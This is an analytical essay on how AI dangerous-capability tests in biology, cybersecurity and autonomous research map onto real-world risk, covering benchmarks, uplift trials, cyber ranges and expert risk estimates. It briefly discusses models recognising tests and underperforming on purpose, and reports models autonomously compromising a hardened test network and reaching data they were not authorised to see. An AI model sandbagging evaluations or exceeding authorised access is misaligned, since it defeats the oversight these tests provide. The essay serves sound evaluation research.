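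Since then the written tests have lost more of their value. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. By mid-2025 this had largely happened to WMDP and the commonly used parts of LAB-Bench, but not to the virology test. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the virology test but still got about half the questions wrong, so it can still rank models. Models' scores can also cluster well below the maximum, as they do on the newer test about human pathogens.

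A more basic criticism is that even a hard exam covers only the start of the harm pathway. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that information is usually an early requirement, and that no harm occurs until someone has made and released a dangerous biological agent. They found no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages. They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They recommend studying the whole chain, including materials, specialised skills and facilities, instead of concentrating on models' knowledge.

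Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now a poor guide to current models, because it was based on systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. But their point about the chain doesn't depend on the model, so it still applies to trials such as Reflection's.

Still, help with an early step such as planning multiplies the chance of the whole attack just as help with a later step would, provided the later steps are no harder for the additional people who reach them. The sceptics' best response is that the chance is so small that it would still be tiny after being multiplied. Someone has to study the later steps to find out whether that is true, and until then the lack of tests there is no more evidence of safety than of danger.

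SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the virology test, has answered the complaint that such tests don't measure what matters. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, evaluations run on a computer, trials in which people do real laboratory work with and without AI, and actual attacks or near misses. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a laboratory trial large enough to be convincing costs millions.

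SecureBio concedes that the connection between scores and potential harm is poorly understood, and lists several ways in which scores go wrong. Most of them make a model look less dangerous than it is. Elicitation may be weak, the model may recognise the test, or a company may suppress performance on a test that would trigger costly safeguards. The main error in the other direction is leakage, where the model has memorised answers that were in its training data. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one, so errors that hide danger deserve more weight.

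This is a good reason to run the tests but a weaker reason to rely on them. SecureBio values cheap tests partly as a way to rule out a danger, but only a low score can do that, and fewer and fewer leading models get one. SecureBio also proposes calibrating cheap tests against occasional laboratory trials, which would give high scores a meaning they lack on their own.

Making a test more realistic can also make it harder to check. SecureBio notes that the closer a biological test comes to a specific threat, the stronger the reason to keep its contents secret, so fewer outsiders can judge whether the test is any good.

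### Cyber: capability is only part of the risk

In cybersecurity, evaluators can come closer to the real step, because a model can attack real software on a private network without hurting anyone. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even an accurate measure of hacking ability would leave out most of what determines the risk. A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency by showing whether the technique would work, but it doesn't show how many attackers would adopt it or how much damage they would do.

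They suggest that adoption depends on whether AI makes an attack cheaper, lets attackers pursue many victims at once, reduces the skill required, and helps them avoid detection. Damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it enables new kinds of attack, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been available since November 2022 and language models write fluent emails at almost no cost. Another organisation's count fell sharply that year, after a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. They also mention researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only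 the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

The phishing figures are early evidence, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may simply be gradual. In their own test, they asked models 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might put to a chatbot, and judged that this use posed only moderate risk. However, none of the questions covered getting into a network or moving between machines inside it. The argument is stronger than the data, because even a perfect cyber test would improve only one of the four estimates in SaferAI's method, the chance of success.

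### The checklist applied to Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no weak route that the designers had planted for models to find, and its defences followed many standard practices. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave the models only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do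 in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the cyber range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%. Chance is therefore a smaller concern than how closely the range resembles a real company.

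| What to compare | In Zero Energy | Effect on the estimated risk to a real company |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the actor | A goal, with no expert guidance | Small for a novice; understates for a skilled gang |
| Length of the task | A median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, ending at administrative control | Overstates, since the attacker has yet to steal or damage anything |
| Hands-on knowledge | Real operating systems, no physical work | Small |
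| Tools and budget | A standard attacker's toolkit, no internet access, modest spending | Understates |
| Active defenders | Automated protection, no security team | Overstates |
| Safeguards | Off | Overstates for the public version |
| Person plus AI, or AI alone | AI alone | Understates |
| Recognising the test | Possible | Small for the two Astra models, since underperforming cannot produce a success |

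The models also started from the wrong position, because an error in the range's router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as an intruder already inside the network. In a coverage table like the one for the invented ransomware attack, Zero Energy would therefore count as strong proxy evidence for gaining administrator rights and spreading through a network, but getting in would still be listed as untested. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

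The target network differed from a real one in smaller ways too. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, which made the network easier to attack. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A model therefore had less to navigate, but it also lacked common ways in, such as an employee clicking a malicious link.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' ability, which a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve. But the results are not a floor for the chance that an attacker gets into a given company, because the missing security team, the head start and the disabled safeguards all make that chance look higher than it is.

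AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to put both models in its top "Critical" category for cyber capability. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The models clearly devised new attacks on a hardened target, but it is harder to defend calling those attacks end-to-end, because a router error had removed the beginning.

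Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons for attackers to adopt a tool: low cost, ease of repeating the attack against many targets, little need for skill, and avoiding detection. At $168 a run and with no expert involved, an attack like this would offer the first three, which makes the result more worrying. The range had no security team, so the test could not show whether the attack would avoid detection.

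Results on real targets are more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, used actual software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated Easy, 30% of those rated Medium, 39% of those rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. (It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are a rough guide to difficulty.) The model won every completed run on Zero Energy, but that record would be a poor predictor of its performance against an arbitrary real system.

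Planted weaknesses can mislead even more. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a study in which all nine models scored near the maximum against a planted flaw but zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. AISI reports elsewhere that several models found and exploited unknown critical flaws in its own live systems, and that the best of them chained flaws together to reach data they were not authorised to see, so the zeros do not show a general limit on AI. The study does show why Zero Energy, which has no planted route, is better evidence than the ranges before it.

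### Autonomy: what a time horizon leaves out

One of the main worries about AI systems that act on their own is that they will automate AI research itself. The best-known measure of progress towards this is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That doesn't mean a model can replace a researcher for any given 27 hours of work.

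Judgement is the largest omission because evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train models on. Choosing a research direction is harder to mark, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's November report therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these failures may not last.

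Test tasks also differ from real research in length. The tasks behind the original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), while a research project can take months. A 50% success rate is also low for work in which each stage depends on the one before. If a project had four such stages and nobody corrected mistakes, a model with a 50% chance of completing each one would finish the project about 6% of the time. Researchers do correct mistakes, so the real figure would be higher, but the time horizon doesn't show how much higher.

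Even as a measure of software skill, hours are an uneven unit. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

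The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a capability threshold based on the rate of progress would be more reliable than one based on a number of hours.

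All these tasks test the model alone, so they can miss a large speedup for people who work with it. In early November METR published a study of research inside Anthropic, which Newsroom America summarises as suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress. Models that can't design a useful evaluation by themselves may still greatly accelerate researchers who supply the judgement, so failures on judgement tasks don't rule out accelerated research.

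The study inside Anthropic comes much closer to the real step than any set of tasks, but outsiders can check much less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. No outsider can recalculate the factor of two the way Fithian and ErnestScribbler could recalculate the time horizons.

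## Checking cheap tests against controlled trials with people

Most proxy tasks test a model by itself, so they cannot measure uplift, which also depends on how well people use the model's help. Measuring uplift takes a controlled trial, in which researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model, randomly choose which of them get the model, and leave the rest with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the same task, and markers score the results without knowing who had the model. In a large trial, random assignment makes the two groups about equally able, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the model.

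The usual summary is the uplift ratio,

U = average result with the model / average result without it

where a ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends also recording how the model does alone, to show whether people add anything or merely pass on its answers. When nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that AI has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial that sign is unreliable. If one novice in twenty could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would still contain no successes about 60% of the time.

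### Trials on paper

Anthropic's two-day planning trial shows how much a result can depend on a few people. Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times, just short of the threshold, and the group with the model averaged 63% ± 13%. In its survey of earlier trials, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of participants at 8 to 10 per group.

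The Opus 4 group would have had to average 70% to reach the threshold of 2.8 times the control group's 25%, and 70% is within the stated margin. If the margin is a 95% confidence interval, the uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to 3 times. If it is the standard deviation among participants, the range is only slightly narrower. Neither calculation allows for error in the control group's score, and the trial therefore could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold.

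Someone whose plan earns 2.5 times as many points is also not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Every plan in the trial contained critical failures, so perhaps none of them would have worked.

Uplift can be larger on narrower tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, although the experts had at most half an hour per question. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the result depends heavily on how typical those ten were.

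The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. A benchmark of the model alone can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice. Uplift could also rise without any change in the model, as people learn to use it.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a much larger planning trial, which Amazon reported in July 2026. They decided what would count as material uplift before they saw the results. Each of the 527 participants, who had little or no scientific training, planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack for an assigned character with a limited budget. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

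One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another used only a search engine, and a third had the model from the start. This let Amazon estimate how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. Amazon counted the uplift as material only if the gain in both comparisons was at least 10% of the rating scale and statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

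Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the criteria. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a trial that measured only one kind of help would have been misleading.

No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from four more hours of work. The rule requires significance in both comparisons after the correction, which makes false alarms rare but also makes it easier to miss a real effect. In biology, "no material uplift" therefore means that the results did not meet the rule. It does not mean that the uplift was shown to be small. Specialists still rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biological plans as good as an expert's or better.

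A separate reliability check shows that thresholds can be arbitrary even when researchers set them in advance. Amazon compared the specialists' estimates of the plans' chances of success with the share of real plots that had reached the point of using a weapon. That share, which served as the threshold, was 7% (3 of 42) for radiological plots and 55% for chemical plots. The chemical plans scored 11%, far below the chemical threshold but above the radiological one.

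### Trials in the laboratory

Researchers have to put people in a laboratory to see whether they can carry out a plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work of this kind. The task was a common, harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

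If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. The gap also shrank after a second attempt, when the count was four against three. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. Watching people work produced more useful findings. When the team tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and voice, its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Even with o1, long answers slowed people down.

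*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which used 153 novices and the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks together served as a proxy for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could make as many attempts as they liked.

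Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result surprised many experts, according to METR (2026), one of whose staff helped run the trial. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to succeed.

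Some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across the tasks, but that count overstates the evidence because anyone who reached a late step in a task had also completed the earlier ones. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

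These models beat experts on written virology questions but helped novices little in the trial. One possible reason is that experts write those questions in technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the hardest planning step, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Better use of the models might have changed the result, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

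The trial is also evidence against a simple version of the sceptics' case. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. Lack of hands-on experience was a smaller obstacle to growing cells than to the rest of the work.

Even this trial left out much of the harm pathway. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a single project. Participants could not study or practise outside their four-hour sessions. The models are also well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

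Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could make the estimate too high or too low. An attacker might be more determined, spend years on the project or recruit someone with training, but would also have to obtain equipment and avoid notice. One capable attacker is enough to cause a disaster, so the best performer in a trial may be more informative than the average. In Reflection's planning trial, the ten users of Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, but one scored 56 and eight scored zero.

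Most trials recruit novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. States and other well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, but a small gain could matter more because they can already do so much. Amazon excluded trained people, reasoning that they could already plan an attack. That is reasonable for a policy about novices, but a good result from such a trial doesn't show that the risk from other people is low.

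### What a small trial can exclude

When a trial finds no significant difference between its groups, the model may give little help, or the trial may have been too small to detect the help it gives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* confuses these two possibilities. Reflection acknowledges that its planning trial had only twenty participants and no statistically significant result, and that one person's score dominated, but then writes that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". A sample this small, with an outlier, is too little evidence for such a strong conclusion.

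To support its claim, Reflection would have needed a comparison group without AI, and would have had to show that any uplift was below some limit. Suppose it had recruited ten more people with only the internet, and all ten had scored zero. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the difference would be 10 percentage points. By a standard method, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from −19 to +40 points. The result would be compatible with a model that raised the share of novices who scored above zero from none to 40%.

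Reflection could easily have seen its actual result even if Beam were very helpful. For example, if 2% of novices would score above zero without AI and Beam raised this to 20%, a tenfold uplift, a group of ten Beam users would still have at most one score above zero about 38% of the time.

A simple formula shows how many people it takes to exclude a given danger. If none of *n* people succeeds, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that satisfies

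(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

That rate is 26% with ten people and 14% with twenty, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 people. A model that let one novice in a hundred succeed could be a serious problem if many people tried, and no trial described here was large enough to rule out that success rate.

The next table compares what remains uncertain after each trial. The range for Romero-Severson and colleagues is calculated from their counts using the standard method for ratios.

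| Trial | With AI against without | Uplift | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: problems on a computer | Accuracy | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Anthropic: written plans | 63% against 25% | 2.53 | About 2 to 3, or wider |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: laboratory, first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 | 3.0 | 0.45 to 20 |
| Hong and colleagues: three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 against 5 of 76 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
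| Reflection: written plans | No group without AI | Unknown | Unknown |

Neither laboratory trial found a significant difference, but the Los Alamos range includes both a harmful effect and a twentyfold improvement, while Hong and colleagues can exclude a tripling of the success rate, though not a doubling. The ranges measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. It would be wrong to average the 4.16 for computer problems with the 0.79 for laboratory work. If anything, the contrast suggests that an assessor needs a separate estimate for each step.

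Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, because so few people succeeded. Under the formula for rule-out claims, an assessor who initially gave a 50% probability that the model had such an effect, and learned only that the trial had found nothing significant, should still put the probability at about 40%.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends replacing "no significant difference" with an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable, and claim safety only if the whole plausible range of uplift lies below that limit. By this standard, Hong and colleagues' result would pass with a limit of 3 times and fail with a limit of 2 times. Researchers have to set the limit first because a developer who had already seen the range could choose 2.7 to make the result pass.

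The paper also argues that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should use large samples and apply only light corrections for multiple comparisons. Amazon's rule tends to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. But the paper's example of the smallest uplift worth detecting is fivefold, which is too high for a developer whose threshold is 2.8. A trial designed to detect a fivefold effect would often miss an effect half that size.

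A trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such trials should aim for statistical significance. They suggest splitting the work into segments, having everyone attempt every segment even if they failed an earlier one, and recording what goes wrong in each. This gives more information per person and shows where the model helps, but a developer who wants to claim that uplift is below some limit will still need a large sample.

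### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A large trial takes months, and developers release new models faster than that. In January 2026 *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore proposed using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. The prediction would take the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is a weight estimated from models that have already been through trials. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that uplift had risen by 0.3 for every ten extra points on a virology exam. A developer whose last model had an uplift of 2 would predict 2.3 for a successor that scored ten points higher. It would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the prediction passed a preset limit.

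The main obstacle now is a lack of data. The paper's table of public trials lists nine uplift ratios from five studies, which cover different tasks. With so few ratios and several benchmarks, a statistician could find benchmark weights that fit the existing ratios almost perfectly but don't predict the results of new trials.

The ratios are noisy too. In the table, Claude Sonnet 3.7 has an uplift of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial and 1.5 in another, although both asked people to plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. A model has only one set of benchmark scores, so no formula based on them could predict both results. Differences between the participants or in how Anthropic ran the trials may explain the gap, but if measured uplift can change that much between similar trials, a predicted rise from 2 to 2.3 means little.

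Even with more data, the prediction would hold only while people turned the models' knowledge into results in the same way as before. Zhang and colleagues' novices achieved less with the models than the models could alone. A better interface or more practice could close that gap and raise uplift without changing any benchmark score. Scores could also keep rising while uplift stalled because people were failing at something the model didn't help with, as they may have been in the laboratory. Once a benchmark is saturated, its score stops moving, and the formula would predict no further change in uplift however much the model improved.

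The prediction also covers only the kind of task used in the past trials, so a formula fitted to planning exercises predicts only scores on planning exercises. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking that uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. Nobody can run the dangerous task, so researchers would have to check with other safe tasks that resemble it. One version of the proposal would accept a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the safe task and uplift on the dangerous one. At that level, the first accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the second.

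A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them would cause a worse failure. Its low scores would produce a low prediction, which would not trigger the trial that might have exposed the error. Developers should therefore schedule some spot checks regardless of the prediction, including on models that the formula rates as safe.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest building benchmarks from trials rather than hoping that existing benchmarks predict uplift. Researchers would run one or more large laboratory trials, find the moments at which AI made a difference, and turn those moments into test questions with video, sound and text. A question might show a novice's failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Developers could put such questions to every new model cheaply, and a high score would be better evidence of uplift than a high score on an exam written by experts. The questions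 would miss any kind of help that the models in the original trials couldn't give, such as directing laboratory robots, so researchers would need to repeat the trials as models change.

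## Converting test results into expected harm

Knowing that a model makes one step of an attack easier does not tell a developer how much harm it might cause. To estimate that, an assessor works out the expected harm of each scenario in the threat model, which is the average harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The assessor estimates expected harm in a world without AI and in a world with it. The difference between the two estimates is the expected harm that AI adds.

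In the invented ransomware attack from the coverage table, a gang succeeded 10.6% of the time without AI and 17.3% of the time when a model helped it deceive employees. Suppose gangs make 1,000 such attempts a year and each success costs the victim $500,000. The model's help then raises expected annual harm from $53 million to $86.5 million. If the model also saves so much labour that gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, expected annual harm rises to $173 million. This second increase is larger than the first, and a test of whether attacks succeed would not detect it.

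### From a benchmark score to a probability

Once SaferAI has chosen its scenarios, it estimates each quantity for attackers who have no useful AI. Murray and colleagues take these baseline numbers from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test this review, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and his task of noticing false numbers was easier than knowing the right ones.

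A baseline without AI also gets harder to check over time. Most of the statistics behind the nine cyber models come from before attackers widely adopted AI, while newer incident data mixes attacks that used AI with attacks that did not.

Murray and colleagues next chose a benchmark as an indicator for each step. They wanted benchmarks that other researchers trust, whose tasks resemble the step, and that models have not yet saturated. They also needed to rank the tasks by difficulty, because their method describes a model by the hardest task it can solve. Cybench tasks can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took on each one. BountyBench has no equally reliable measure, so they had an AI model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

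Experts then estimate how likely an attacker who has the model is to complete this step, assuming a given task is the hardest the model can solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts make this estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and each estimate gives one point on a curve from benchmark performance to probability. When a new model comes out, an assessor can read the attacker's probability of success off the curve without asking the experts again.

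The method assumes that a model which solves a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. AI models don't always behave this way, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven results on Irregular's challenges suggest. The experts also have to guess what else a model could do if it could solve a given task, and their guesses may be quite different.

SaferAI collects the answers using a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The group then discusses the answers, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, without having to agree. Each expert then makes a second, private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. For every quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the true value lies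 between the lowest and highest. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

In the last stage, SaferAI combines the estimates for the separate quantities using Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each quantity from a distribution fitted to one expert's answers, then multiplies the values to get one possible level of harm. Repeating this many times shows how likely each level is. Multiplying only the best guesses would hide the uncertainty, while multiplying all the highest values would exaggerate it, since an expert's best guesses are unlikely to all be far too low. SaferAI runs the simulation for each expert and pools the results rather than averaging them, so disagreements between experts widen the final range.

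Suppose a harm estimate is the product of four quantities, each with a 5% chance of being more than three times its best guess. Multiplying the four high values gives 81 times the central estimate, which is the product of the best guesses. If the errors are independent and follow the lognormal distribution usually used in such simulations, the product has only a 5% chance of exceeding 9 times the central estimate. But an expert who underrates AI at one step has probably underrated it at the others, and in that case a sensible upper limit is between 9 and 81 times the central estimate.

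### What the experts estimated

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to convert benchmark results into risk estimates for a single step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal gang has tricked its way into a large American company and now has to develop and install malware. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that the gang would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure taken from professional forecasters. The experts then considered five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, including discussion.

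The experts put the gang's chance of success at 30–35% with the best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changed, a rise from 25% to 65% would make the whole attack 2.6 times as likely. By July 2026 the best models were solving about 93% of Cybench, so the higher range is now the relevant one and the benchmark is nearly saturated.

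The panel was very small. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. If that left five, one expert answering 50% while the other four stayed at 25% would have raised the average to 30%, so the smaller uplift could reflect one person's opinion. The experts also disagreed widely, and they estimated only one step, for a gang with full access to the model's abilities.

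SaferAI's nine cyber models cover whole attacks. Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems at the time of their 2025 study raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. Across the nine models, a system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks raised the estimates significantly further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The added harm came from all four quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, and damage), and the most important one varied between scenarios. This supports the argument that a test of hacking skill measures only part of the risk.

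Of the 14 tactics in the MITRE catalogue, AI helped most with breaking into systems, running malicious code, and causing the final damage. In the cyber range that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses as evidence, models struggled most with moving between machines and getting data out. These findings are compatible because the first concerns where AI helps attackers and the second concerns where AI itself struggles. But an assessor who used only the first to decide what to test could easily neglect the steps that models still struggle to complete.

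Nine human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate a panel of specialists going through the same rounds of estimation. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. This makes the method much cheaper, but the simulated panel can be compared with a human one only for the ransomware scenario, which had both.

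In that scenario, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. The simulated experts differed more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where they often predicted much less uplift. As a result, their estimate of total risk was lower, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They were also more certain than the human experts, especially about very capable AI.

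Human and simulated experts can agree on probabilities and still differ widely on expected harm, because expected harm also depends on the number of attempts and the damage, and these quantities multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both groups think AI doubles the chance of success. The humans think it also triples the number of attempts and doubles the damage, while the simulated experts put both increases at 1.5 times. The humans' estimate of expected harm then rises twelvefold and the simulated experts' estimate 4.5-fold. Neither group's answers have been verified, so nobody knows which estimate would be closer to the truth. But for eight of the nine scenarios, the published uplift comes from simulated experts, which gave lower and more confident answers than humans in the one direct comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for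 now.

### Attacks by lone individuals

There is far less data on biology than on cybercrime, but Righetti (2025) of GovAI attempted a similar calculation for one scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In this scenario, one to five people make a known virus and release it to cause an epidemic. Righetti asks what would follow if a trial found that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. The scenario also assumes that AI helps them write a satisfactory plan for the rest of the attack.

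The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the money and education to try; the share who could succeed in a laboratory; the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and the police; the share who would try in a given year; the chance that a release grows into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people; and the number of deaths in such an epidemic. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. In the table, arrows show the values that change when AI crosses the threshold.

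| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts per year (product) | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

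Righetti labels the third row of his tables as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it in his calculations as the share who get through.

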